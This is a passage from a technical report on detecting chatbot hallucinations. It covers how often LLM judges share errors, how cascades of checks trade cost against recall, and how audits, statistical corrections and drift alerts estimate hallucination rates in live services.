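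Agreement between the judges was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed. All nine agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. The table compares the panel's majority vote with its best single judge on four datasets. The last column gives Kohli's estimate for judges with the same accuracy but independent errors, allowing for some items being harder than others.

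| Task | Best judge | Vote of nine | Vote with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (MNLI) | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two answers (RewardBench) | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The panel's only win was by 0.2 percentage points, or two items in 1,000.

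The study tests only entailment, which is the comparison step of a document check. It leaves out splitting answers, finding evidence and judging facts from memory. It also deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may be readings that a large minority of annotators also chose. But ambiguity does not explain most of the overlap, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

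Rewording the prompt, reordering the labels and raising the temperature made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason first raised r to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models on the same three collections of entailment and explanation items and still got only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes.

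Other panels share fewer errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) made ten judges from five small open models with two prompts each, and had them choose the better of two answers. The judges' r was 0.21, which gives about 3.5 effective votes, but their average accuracy was only about 63%. Three frontier models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, averaged 92% on the same kind of question, but their r was 0.56. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with the roughly 98% expected if their errors were independent.

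The frontier models' errors were only weakly correlated with the small models' errors (0.07). Adding five small judges to six frontier judges doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's vote was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the frontier trio's. On a second dataset, where the frontier models had a smaller lead in accuracy, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% to 68.0%. Judges with different errors seem to help only if they are also accurate enough.

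A high n_eff doesn't guarantee an accurate vote either. Hossain and colleagues simulated mistakes concentrated in a group of judges that favoured answers in a particular position. When these mistakes affected 20% of the items, n_eff had risen from 3.4 to 6.0, but only 79% of the verdicts backed by at least three-quarters of the judges were right. n_eff is best used to discount apparent agreement, not to predict a panel's accuracy.

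### Why models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often, but accuracy mattered more. The more accurate two models were, the more often their errors matched, even if they had different designs and came from different companies. Buying judges from several vendors therefore gives limited protection, especially if a company buys the most accurate model from each.

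Detectors likely share some errors because developers train on much the same public text, so their models can learn the same misconceptions. Models can also be misled by names that often appear together. If a researcher called Hartmann appears in many texts about sleep, a model may credit Hartmann with a napping study that someone else wrote. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that the more often the names in a question and an answer occurred together, the more confident and consistent models became, even when they were wrong. Every detector tested got worse as this association grew, and most were barely better than chance where it was strongest.

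Detectors can also be related through their training data. Perplexity's Decider is a decision model, which returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) note in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that the Decider's training code uses labels written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that paired the Decider with an OpenAI judge might therefore mistake their verdicts for independent ones.

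Unrelated models can make the same mistake when they lack the same evidence. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions without letting them search. On average, 87% of the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option. Some of the hardest questions concerned a government resolution that the prompt did not include, and another depended on a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data. Document checkers have the same weakness. If the shop's help page still gives the old 30-day return period, five checkers reading that page will all approve an answer that repeats it.

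Some apparent shared errors are mistakes in the benchmark. One of the law questions that 14 of the 15 models failed had an answer option reading "thirty percent (10%)".

### The panel or its best member

On the Colombian questions, a majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843 (257 correct answers). The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average score was 0.746 across all 15, but Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 0.905 (276 correct answers).

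Much of the dispute in the research can be resolved by distinguishing the average judge from the best one. Verga and colleagues' 2024 study of judge panels is often cited to support using several small models instead of one large one. As Kohli points out, the study compared panels with the average judge, which a panel beats easily because some of its members' individual mistakes cancel out. Kohli compares panels with the best judge, whose correct verdicts weaker judges can outvote. The same panel can therefore do better than its average member and worse than its best.

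Manrique and colleagues also observe that at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, and take this as a sign that the models collectively know the answers. This is weak evidence, because if 15 people guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The models did not guess at random, but one correct answer among 15 is still little evidence of knowledge, and a service would have no way to tell which model to believe.

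In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judge configurations that checked labels for e-commerce data outperformed every one of its members. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36, so together they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, almost the same as in Kohli's study. Correlated errors limit how much voting can gain, but the gain also depends on how unequal the judges are. Voting tends to dilute a judge that is much better than the others, but if the judges are about equally good, even two or three effective votes can be enough for a gain.

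As in the tests of UQLM, researchers identified the best judge only after seeing the results. In Kohli's study, the best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, although both datasets test entailment. A panel at least protects a company without graded answers from picking a bad judge. This argument for a panel is much weaker once the company has graded a few hundred answers from its own service.

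### Whether better weighting helps

A better way of combining votes than counting them equally might recover part of the panel's shortfall. Kohli tested one method that estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes and another that weights judges by their accuracy on labelled items. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's actual performance and the performance predicted for independent judges on any of the four datasets. A third method, which gave less weight to judges whose errors were correlated, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

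Kohli also mentions CARE, a method that models the shared causes of judges' scores and cut aggregation error by up to 25% in its developers' tests. Kohli argues that CARE would face the same limit but did not test it. CARE could therefore do better than Kohli expects, particularly where the judges share an easily identified bias, such as a preference for long answers, but weighting their scores differently cannot supply a fact that all of them lack.

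Hossain and colleagues ran the test closest to hallucination detection. They developed one filter that discounts agreement between correlated judges and another that looks for support from outside a group with a known bias. The second filter helped when the researchers created the kind of error it was designed for. On eight sets of claims with source documents, neither filter was more precise than a plain majority vote.

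Changing the members of a panel may work better than changing their weights. In their 32-judge study, Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members, swapping models ranked in the top six for models ranked 15th or lower. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and the errors became more varied. A weaker judge that makes different errors can be more useful than a strong judge that duplicates another, though a gain of one point is small for a company that has to label data to find the right replacement.

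### Do unlike detectors share fewer errors?

The judges in all these panels do the same job. *When the Wrong Key Wins* points out that detectors using different signals observe different parts of the process that produces an answer. Such detectors should therefore be more likely to complement each other.

Companies and researchers often assume this independence without measuring it. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. To measure the system's hallucination rate, the study used a specialised detector and then had GPT-5 review everything the detector flagged. The study concludes that "the audit shares no blind spot with what it audits" because GPT-5 comes from a different family than the other models. The studies of judge errors don't support that inference. GPT-5 also reviewed only flagged answers, so it could not catch hallucinations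 that the detector missed.

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) provides counts that let readers calculate the overlap between two different signals. Llama-3-8B answered 500 trivia questions and got 205 wrong. One detector looked for contradictions among five sampled answers, and the other used the true-or-false check, P(True).

| | Of 205 wrong answers | Of 295 right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both | 119 | 29 |
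| Flagged by sampling only | 23 | 29 |
| Flagged by P(True) only | 28 | 35 |
| Flagged by neither | 35 | 202 |

Both detectors missed 35 of the wrong answers, or 17%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed about 9%. The correlation between their errors is 0.40 among the wrong answers and 0.37 across all 500, close to the 0.39 that Kohli found between judges. The tasks differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but these two different procedures shared errors about as much as two language models doing the same task. A plausible reason is that both procedures measure the same model's confidence.

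Flagging an answer when either detector flags it would raise recall from 72% for P(True) alone to 83%, but it would also raise the false-alarm rate from 22% to 32%. If P(True)'s scores are bell-shaped, loosening its threshold to reach the same 32% false-alarm rate would give a recall of about 81%, so the second detector adds only about two points. A weighted combination of the scores could do somewhat better.

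The overlap varies widely between datasets and models. Across 12 combinations, a judge and one of the other two kinds of detector disagreed on 4% to 57% of the hallucinations. Chauhan also reports that combining detectors usually beat the best judge, by more than 0.08 AUROC on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. But on GPT-4o's answers to PopQA, one token-probability score reached an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.74 for the best judge, so much of an ensemble's advantage over the judge could come from that one score.

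### Where every internal signal fails

Detectors that depend on the model's confidence should fail together when the model is confidently wrong. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) tested this with four such detectors, including perplexity and a version of SelfCheckGPT. Their scores clearly separated consistent answers from inconsistent ones, but separated correct answers from incorrect ones much less well. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) studied models that write by refining a whole text over several steps. Wrong answers that the models repeated in every sample were harder to detect, both by comparing samples and by examining the refinement steps within a single sample.

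Chauhan found an extreme case in questions that have no answer. Three models invented answers to about 90% of 500 such questions. With GPT-4o, 13 of 15 detectors did worse than chance, and the best, a judge from another company, had an AUROC of 0.53. When Chauhan combined detectors, the AUROC stayed between 0.41 and 0.61 whatever the weights. Chauhan graded each answer by searching it for expressions of uncertainty, which may have misjudged some sensible replies, but better grading is unlikely to make these detectors look good. A service would do better to recognise unanswerable questions before the model replies.

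### Different designs, similar errors

Judges that work differently can still fail on the same items. Rao and Callison-Burch compared a decision model called Jev with three language models that reasoned before scoring answers against a rubric. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. People had disagreed about most of Jev's confident errors, so some may reflect disputed labels rather than mistakes. Rubric scoring is also a broader task than finding hallucinations.

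Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested the Decider, four other decision models and GPT-6 Sol on five kinds of hallucination. They measured the overlap between two judges' errors as the number of items both got wrong divided by the number at least one got wrong. For the Decider and GPT-6 Sol, this overlap ranged from 0.13 on answers checked against documents to 0.50 on logical contradictions.

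The 0.13 mostly reflects how readily each judge flagged answers, so it is weak evidence for combining the two. On the document checks, the Decider missed 31.5% of hallucinations and raised few false alarms, while GPT-6 Sol missed only 5.9% but wrongly flagged 28.8% of the sound answers. The two judges mostly made opposite kinds of error, so few of their errors could coincide. Their misses still overlapped heavily. The published rates imply that GPT-6 Sol missed about 56 hallucinations and that the Decider missed at least 45 of those, compared with about 18 if their misses were independent. The two therefore behave almost like one detector at two thresholds, and flagging an answer when either judge did would catch hardly more hallucinations than GPT-6 Sol catches alone.

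In the same study, a majority vote of the three best decision models gained about one point of balanced accuracy over the best single model on two kinds of factual error but did worse on the other three kinds of hallucination. Using a second model only when the best one had low confidence worked better, with gains of 1.9 to 3.3 points on factual errors and document checks. It did not help with logical contradictions, where the decision models had the most errors in common.

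Signals can complement each other even when they use the same document, as the gain from combining LettuceDetect with a probe showed. A difference in design is a reason to test two detectors together, but a company can't infer from it how many errors they share.

### Improving one detector instead of adding another

With the shared blind spot, the three detectors in the example caught 79.8% of hallucinations at a false-alarm rate of 14.3%. If the company instead improved one detector from 70% to 80% recall while keeping its false-alarm rate at 5%, that detector alone would catch about as many hallucinations and raise 475 false alarms a week instead of about 1,355. For bell-shaped scores, the improvement would require raising the detector's AUROC from about 0.94 to 0.96. That may be difficult, but the company would have only one detector to run and recalibrate.

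Adding a fourth detector with the same blind spot would lower the share of missed hallucinations from 20.2% to 20.0%. If the fourth detector could catch half of the hallucinations that the first three cannot detect, and matched them on the rest, the share would fall to about 10%. In either case the false-alarm rate would rise to 18.5%, assuming false alarms are independent. The second kind of detector is worth considering, but it probably needs evidence that the others lack, such as the shop's current rules or a catalogue of publications. The company could also give that evidence to the detector it already has. For Colombian law, Manrique and colleagues similarly recommend better individual models or access to legal sources rather than a vote.

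To choose between these options, a company can run the candidate detector on graded answers that include hallucinations its current detector missed. The candidate's recall on those misses matters more than its overall recall. A candidate with 80% overall recall that catches none of them adds nothing to a service that flags an answer when any detector does, while one with 30% may be valuable if it catches half of them with few false alarms. The company should then loosen the current detector's threshold until it raises as many false alarms as the two detectors together. If it then catches as many hallucinations as the two together, the second detector is unnecessary.

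## Running the checks in a live service

A detector that catches new hallucinations may still be too slow or expensive to run on every answer. A service can run the detector while the user waits, which lets the service withhold a bad answer, or run it later on a sample of past answers. Langfuse's *Hallucination detection for LLM apps*, a guide from the maker of an open-source monitoring platform, warns that the platform's judge scores arrive after the response is sent, so they can't block it. The scores can still show how often a service hallucinates and whether the problem is getting worse.

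| Detector | Before the user sees the answer | In a later audit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules for numbers and citations | On every answer | On every answer |
| Token probabilities and probes | On every answer, with access to the model | Only if the service saved the data |
| Small document checker | When the service has the source | When the service saved the source |
| Judge model | When users can wait a few seconds | On a sample |
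| Consistency sampling | On short or risky answers | On a sample |
| Web search for each claim | Rarely | On a small sample |

Many chatbots show text as the model writes it. If a detector needs the whole answer, the service must hold back the text until both the model and the check have finished. A probe that scores each token can run while the text appears, but the user may have already read an invented name by the time the probe flags it.

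### A cheap check first

A cascade runs a cheap check on every answer and an expensive check only on the answers that the cheap one flags. Suppose the cheap check costs 1 unit per answer, the expensive one costs 50, and the cheap one flags 20% of 10,000 answers. The total cost is

10,000 × 1 + 2,000 × 50 = 110,000 units,

compared with 500,000 for running the expensive check on everything.

The saving reduces recall somewhat. If 500 of the answers are hallucinated and the cheap check flags 90% of them, 450 reach the expensive check and the other 50 are missed. If the expensive check catches 85% of the 450, the cascade catches about 383, an overall recall of 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5%.

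The cascade also raises fewer false alarms, because it flags a sound answer only if both checks wrongly flag it. Of the 2,000 answers sent on to the expensive check, 1,550 are sound. The results below assume that the expensive check wrongly flags 10% of sound answers and that the two checks err independently.

| Arrangement | Cost in units | Hallucinations caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
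| Expensive check on every answer | 500,000 | 425 | 950 | 31% |
| Cascade | 110,000 | 383 | 155 | 71% |

Shared errors affect a cascade differently from a vote in which any one detector can flag an answer. If the expensive check would also miss the 50 hallucinations that the cheap check misses, the cascade still catches all 425 that the expensive check would catch alone. Shared false alarms do more harm, because all 950 remain if the cheap check forwards every sound answer that the expensive check wrongly flags.

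With more than two checks, the cost per answer is

C = c₁ + β₁c₂ + β₁β₂c₃ + …,

where c is the cost of each check and β is the share of answers it sends on. *The Alignment Tax* (2026), which gives this formula, points out that a cascade never costs more than running all its checks on every answer. It can cost more than running the expensive check alone, however. If the cheap check cost 10 units instead of 1, this would happen once it sent on more than 80% of the answers. In the paper's own cascade, the first check settled 57% of queries, and the total cost was about 72% of running every check.

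The best share of inputs to send on to an expensive detector depends on the data. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) reports that on one dataset, sending 10% preserved most of that detector's accuracy, but the trade-off between accuracy and cost quickly worsened as the share grew.

A cascade can also look reliable just because it flags nearly everything. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) therefore recommends reporting both coverage (the share of requests the service answers) and selective risk (the error rate among those answers). If the service in the example withheld every flagged answer, the cascade would have 95% coverage and 1.2% selective risk, compared with 86% and 0.9% for the expensive check alone.

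The delivery company DoorDash built a cascade for a chatbot that helps its couriers. *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the company first tried a more sophisticated check, but it was slow and used too many tokens. The replacement starts by measuring how closely each reply matches passages from the help articles. Only replies that match poorly go to a language model, which checks whether the articles support them. Couriers see a reply only if it passes.

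DoorDash says the system cut hallucinations by 90% and serious compliance problems by 99%, but Jia and colleagues do not explain how the company measured either figure. The first check could also miss a reply that copies a help article but changes "14 days" to "30 days". The reply would still closely resemble the article, so it could pass without reaching the language model. In a later post, DoorDash reports another 90% cut after testing dozens of changes to the model's prompts and context. If both figures are right, better inputs can help as much as a detector.

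### HaluGate, stage by stage

vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes HaluGate, a cascade from the developers of vLLM, open-source software for running language models. It compares an answer with information that the model got from a tool, such as a database. In the example, a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was built. The tool returns "1887-1889" and a height of 330 metres, but the model answers that the tower dates from 1950 and is 500 metres tall.

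| Stage | Result in the example | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the question | Factual, so the answer needs checking | 12 ms |
| Collect the tool's output | Dates and height | 1 ms |
| Mark unsupported tokens in the answer | "1950" and "500 meters" | 45 ms |
| Compare each marked passage with the output | Both contradict it | 18 ms |

The classifier reads the question before the model answers. If the user wants a poem, an opinion or help with code, HaluGate skips the other stages. If the question is factual but no tool has supplied information, HaluGate has nothing to compare the answer with, so it labels the answer unverified. Only factual questions with tool output go through all four stages.

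The third stage uses a token classifier modelled on LettuceDetect, with a stricter threshold of 0.8 for marking a token as unsupported. An entailment model then checks whether the tool's output supports each flagged passage, contradicts it or does neither, and HaluGate drops the flag if the output supports the passage. The developers first tried training one model to both find and classify the errors, but its F1 was only 21.7%.

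The stages' median times add up to 76 milliseconds and their 99th-percentile times to 162, which is short compared with the several seconds a model may need to write an answer. The checks take longer on long documents, where the token classifier alone needs about 125 milliseconds for 4,000 tokens of context and 365 for 16,000.

Accuracy is a bigger limitation than speed. The token classifier has an F1 of 59%. According to vLLM, it misses nearly half of hallucinations, and a third of its flags are wrong. The entailment model can remove wrong flags but can't add missing ones. Even if it removed every false alarm and kept every correct flag, recall would stay at about 53% and F1 would reach only 69%. Recall for whole answers may be higher, since finding one of several errors is enough to flag an answer.

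The question classifier can also let hallucinations through. It was 96.4% accurate on validation data, but it deliberately skips coding questions, and models invent things in code too, as the tests of impossible coding requests showed. vLLM reports that about 35% of production queries are not factual and that skipping them makes the system 72.2% more efficient. Skipping 35% of the checks can't save more than 35% of the work, so the 72.2% figure must include something else. HaluGate's design suits a service that gets its facts from tools, but all the performance figures come from its developers.

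### Choosing a detector by predicted risk

A service can predict how risky an answer is and choose one detector accordingly, instead of running checks in sequence. *HalluScan* proposes a classifier that predicts this risk from features such as the question's complexity, the answer's length, and whether the answer contains numbers or citations.

| Predicted risk | Detector | Share of answers | Extra model calls | AUROC of the detector |
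|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Entailment model | 40% | 0 | 0.584 |
| Medium | Consistency sampling | 25% | 5 | 0.638 |
| High | Self-evaluation | 35% | 5 | 0.688 |

In self-evaluation, the model rates the claims in its own answer from 1 to 10. *HalluScan* abbreviates this as SE, which is easy to confuse with semantic entropy (SemE in the paper). With routing, an answer needs three extra calls on average, compared with five for self-evaluation, but the estimated AUROC falls from 0.688 to 0.634. If the scores follow a bell curve, that would lower recall from about 28% to 21% at a 10% false-alarm rate.

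The 0.634 is only the average of the three detectors' AUROCs, weighted by the share of answers each one checks: 0.40 × 0.584 + 0.25 × 0.638 + 0.35 × 0.688. It therefore doesn't include any benefit from the risk classifier sending the right answers to the right detector. By the same arithmetic, sending a random 60% of answers to self-evaluation and the rest to the entailment model would give 0.646 at the same cost.

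*HalluScan* calls its estimate an upper bound, and a real system could easily do worse. The entailment model's raw scores run much higher than those from consistency sampling, so without calibration a single threshold would mainly flag answers the service had classified as low risk. The data also cover only 600 answers from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, so the result shows how much routing might save but doesn't establish that it works.

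### What a cascade's own figures miss

If a company counts only the errors its detector finds, its dashboard leaves out the ones that reach users. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured these missed errors on school mathematics, where they could check every answer. A small model solved the problems, and GPT-4o-mini judged the solutions without access to the correct answers. The researchers replaced each rejected solution with a stronger model's answer and retrained the small model several times on these replacements.

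The judge rated about 3% of the answers that users would receive as wrong. The true figure ranged from 14% to 32%, because retraining made the small model worse and the judge failed to detect the decline. Without retraining, the true figure stayed near 13%. Each result comes from one training run, so the exact range could change, but the gap between the judge's figure and the true one is too large to be due to chance.

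Replacing the answering model can make a cheap judge less effective. As the answering model grew from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the share of its errors that GPT-4o-mini accepted rose from 12% to 55%. The larger model made fewer errors, but they were more convincing. On harder problems, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1 as the judge cut the share of errors accepted from 42% to about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of the solutions although only 39% were wrong, so nearly half the problems went to the expensive model. These models are old and the tests cover only mathematics, but a company that upgrades its chatbot has good reason to test its judge again.

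The checks may also fail for reasons unrelated to the judge's ability. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 defects in them. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the notes had no effect because the gate did not use the judge's assessment. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. A program generated the conversations and favoured difficult cases, so the judge might miss less in ordinary traffic, but the gate would still not use its assessment.

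*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a system in which 67 checks ran as empty commands for months before anyone noticed. The system's developers now test each detector by switching it off and confirming that a known error gets through. All six known errors got through, which showed that the detectors had been stopping them. But the same detectors caught none of four errors of an unfamiliar kind. A company can run a similar test by regularly sending planted hallucinations through the live system and checking that they are stopped.

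### Auditing a sample

An audit can use slower detectors because nobody is waiting for the answer. Langfuse recommends running free rules on all traffic, then having a judge assess every answer the rules flag and a sample of the others. Its guide says judging 5% to 10% of traffic is usually enough to see a trend. People review the judge's flags where mistakes would be serious.

Instacart, a grocery delivery company, uses language models to audit its customer support chatbot. In *Turbocharging Customer Support Chatbot Development with LLM-Based Automated Evaluation*, Wu explains that the company samples conversations by topic and scores each one on yes-or-no criteria, including factual correctness. In one version, a model playing a critical customer looks for faults, a second model defends the chatbot, and a third reads both assessments and decides. Staff compared the results with human ratings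 and kept revising the criteria until the two agreed well.

Wu reports that the debate was over 90% accurate on criteria that depend on knowledge of Instacart's business. When errors are rare, an audit can miss many of them and still have high accuracy. Recall, the share of errors that the audit finds, would be more useful, but measuring it requires people to read conversations that the judge passed. A team at DoorDash does this with random transcripts and uses the results to adjust the company's automatic checks.

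An audit that includes every flagged answer but only a sample of the rest has to give the sampled answers more weight when estimating the hallucination rate. Suppose a detector with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate flags 1,350 of 10,000 answers, and 400 of those flagged are hallucinated. The other 8,650 contain 100 hallucinations, so a 5% sample of about 433 should contain five. Pooling the two groups without weights gives 405 hallucinations in 1,783 answers, or 23%. Counting each sampled answer 20 times gives 400 + 5 × 20 = 500 hallucinations, the correct 5% of all traffic.

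### Estimating the hallucination rate from flags

Companies would like to estimate the hallucination rate without grading so many answers. The share of flagged answers can't be used directly, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed hallucinations:

share flagged = recall × rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − rate).

Solving for the rate gives

rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate).

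*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for screening tests. In the audit, the detector flagged 13.5% of answers, so the estimated hallucination rate is (0.135 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 5%.

The estimate depends on accurate error rates. Suppose the provider updates the judge model and the false-alarm rate rises to 12%. The judge now flags 15.4% of answers. If the company still uses the old 10%, it gets (0.154 − 0.10) ÷ 0.70 = 7.7%, and hallucinations appear to have risen by half although the chatbot hasn't changed. If recall drops to 60% instead, the judge flags 12.5% and the estimate falls to 3.6%. The service then appears to improve even though more hallucinations reach users.

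Even without drift, the company has to measure the detector's error rates on graded answers, and small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If the detector wrongly flags 20 of 200 sound answers, the false-alarm rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 14%. The estimated hallucination rate would be 10% if the false-alarm rate were 6%, and below zero if it were 14%.

This happened in an audit, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which applied the correction to recommendations of items that might not exist in a shop's or website's catalogue. For films, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected hallucination rates were negative. The judge's error rate also varied from 2% on films to 22% on Amazon products, so a rate measured on one catalogue would not have worked for the others.

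The estimate is more uncertain when the detector is weak. In the 5% example, each percentage point of error in the false-alarm rate shifts the estimate by about 1.4 points. If recall were 30%, the shift would be about 4.8 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when recall and the false-alarm rate are close together. The correction also fails when a detector flags nothing, as the food-ordering agent's gate did. Zhang and colleagues point out that the estimated rate is then zero or negative, however many defects there are.

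Grading answers directly is often easier for a single measurement. To estimate the rate in the example to within one percentage point, the company would need to grade about 1,800 random answers. With the correction, it would need about 6,400 sound answers just to measure the false-alarm rate precisely enough.

The correction becomes worthwhile if the company can keep using the same error rates for months or for several chatbots. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that this is possible if the judge behaves the same way on each model's answers. That assumption is risky because the judge that Rajput and colleagues tested missed far more of a larger model's errors than of a small one's. The graded answers must also resemble the traffic. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that error rates from examples chosen for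 convenience can make the correction wrong.

### Adding a small graded sample

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a small set of human grades with a detector's output on much more data. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a growing literature that applies it to AI evaluation. For a hallucination rate, the estimate is

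rate = rate in the graded sample + λ × (share flagged in all traffic − share flagged in the sample).

Suppose a company has 100,000 answers, and its detector flags 13.5% of them. People grade a random 1,000 and find that 5.6% are hallucinated, but the detector flags 14.2% of that sample. The sample therefore probably has a slightly higher share of hallucinations than the traffic as a whole, so the estimate should be lower than 5.6%. The correction subtracts the 0.7-point difference between the two flag rates, multiplied by a number λ. In the original method λ is 1, which gives 5.6 − 0.7 = 4.9%. A later version, PPI++, chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible.

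The choice of λ matters a lot when a detector raises many false alarms. At a true rate of 5%, the 1,000 human grades alone would give a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. Adding the example's detector with λ = 1 would increase the margin to 2.0 points, because the false alarms add more noise than the extra data remove. The best λ, about 0.28, reduces the margin to 1.2 points and gives an estimate of 5.4%.

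That is a modest gain, equal to grading about 250 more answers. With a detector that has 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, the gain would equal grading more than 3,000 extra answers. Prediction-powered inference therefore saves the most grading when the detector is accurate.

The graded sample also protects the estimate from drift in the detector. If the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 12%, the detector flags more answers both in the sample and in the rest of the traffic, and the change cancels out on average. This works only if the sample comes from the same period as the traffic, so the company has to keep grading new answers.

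The method can't correct the graders' mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that if a company treats human labels as the truth, its estimates of a judge's recall and false-alarm rate actually measure agreement with the graders. If the company knows the graders' error rates, it can correct for them, provided that the judge and the graders err independently.

### Why drift alerts go off when nothing has changed

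Many companies set an alert for when a quality score changes. A common statistical test has a 5% chance of a false alert when nothing has changed. If a company runs it on new data every day for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alert is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Tracking several scores or topics raises that chance further.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a repeated test for changes in a judge's scoring, using ratings of chatbot answers and of summaries. After every new observation, the test compared recent differences between the judge's scores and human scores with their usual level. In runs where nothing had changed, it gave a false alert 75% of the time on chatbot answers and 67% of the time on summaries. When the judge did change, some alerts came before the change.

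Small batches can cause the same problem. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested the population stability index, which sorts data into bins and compares the share in each bin with a reference. With 50 records a day, the index raised a false alert on all 30 days. With 200 a day, it raised false alerts on an average of 1.6 days. Splitting 50 records into ten bins leaves about five in each, so the shares vary widely by chance. The study used census data instead of language-model scores, but a company that audits 50 answers a day would have just as few in each bin.

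A stricter threshold for each test is a simple remedy, but it makes real changes harder to detect. Li instead uses a test that stays valid no matter how often someone checks it. The test starts with a value of 1 and multiplies it after each observation, by more than 1 if the observation suggests a change and by less than 1 if it doesn't. As long as nothing has changed, the multiplier averages no more than 1, so the chance that the value ever reaches 10 is at most one in ten. In the experiments, about 3% of the runs without a change gave a false alert.

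A real alert can come from a change in either the chatbot or the judge. In the earlier example, the share of flagged answers rose because the judge's false-alarm rate went from 10% to 12%, even though the chatbot hadn't changed. To tell the two causes apart, Li has the judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. Changes in the chatbot can't affect these scores, so if they shift, the judge has changed.

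To detect a change in the judge, the fixed set has to be large enough and the judge has to rescore it often enough. Li tested this by replacing one Gemini judge with another that gave slightly higher scores. With 200 graded answers and one rescored for every five new answers, the test detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 graded answers and one rescored for every 20 new answers, it detected the change in only four of 60 runs on each task. In the better setup, a cheap judge scored everything, and a strong judge scored the fixed set and about 30% of new answers. This cost about 64% as much as using the strong judge on every answer.

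Some changes in a judge's results are too small to attribute to any cause. Airbnb's *From weeks to a day* reports that the same judge's results varied by about 1% between runs on identical data, while the improvements the company wanted to measure were often only 1% to 3%. Before setting an alert, a company can run its judge several times on the fixed set to measure how much the results vary.

A fixed set also can't show that users have started asking different questions. If more users ask for recipes or business names, a detector based on consistency sampling will raise more false alarms even though neither the chatbot nor the detector has changed. The scores on the fixed set will stay the same, so the company will need newly graded answers to find the cause.

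## What happens to a flagged answer and whether fewer users are misled

A flag protects users only if the service does something useful with the answer. The service can withhold the answer, have the model rewrite it, fetch evidence and try again, show it with the doubtful part marked, or send it to a person. The choice affects where the detector's threshold should be and how many people believe something false.

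### What a service can do with a flagged answer

Withholding flagged answers stops every hallucination the detector catches, but also removes the sound answers it flags by mistake. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) acknowledges that misses by its proposed detector may lead users to trust bad answers, and that false alarms may suppress good ones. At a 5% base rate, the detector with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate withholds more than two sound answers for every hallucination it stops. A customer who gets no answer about a refund may look for one somewhere less reliable.

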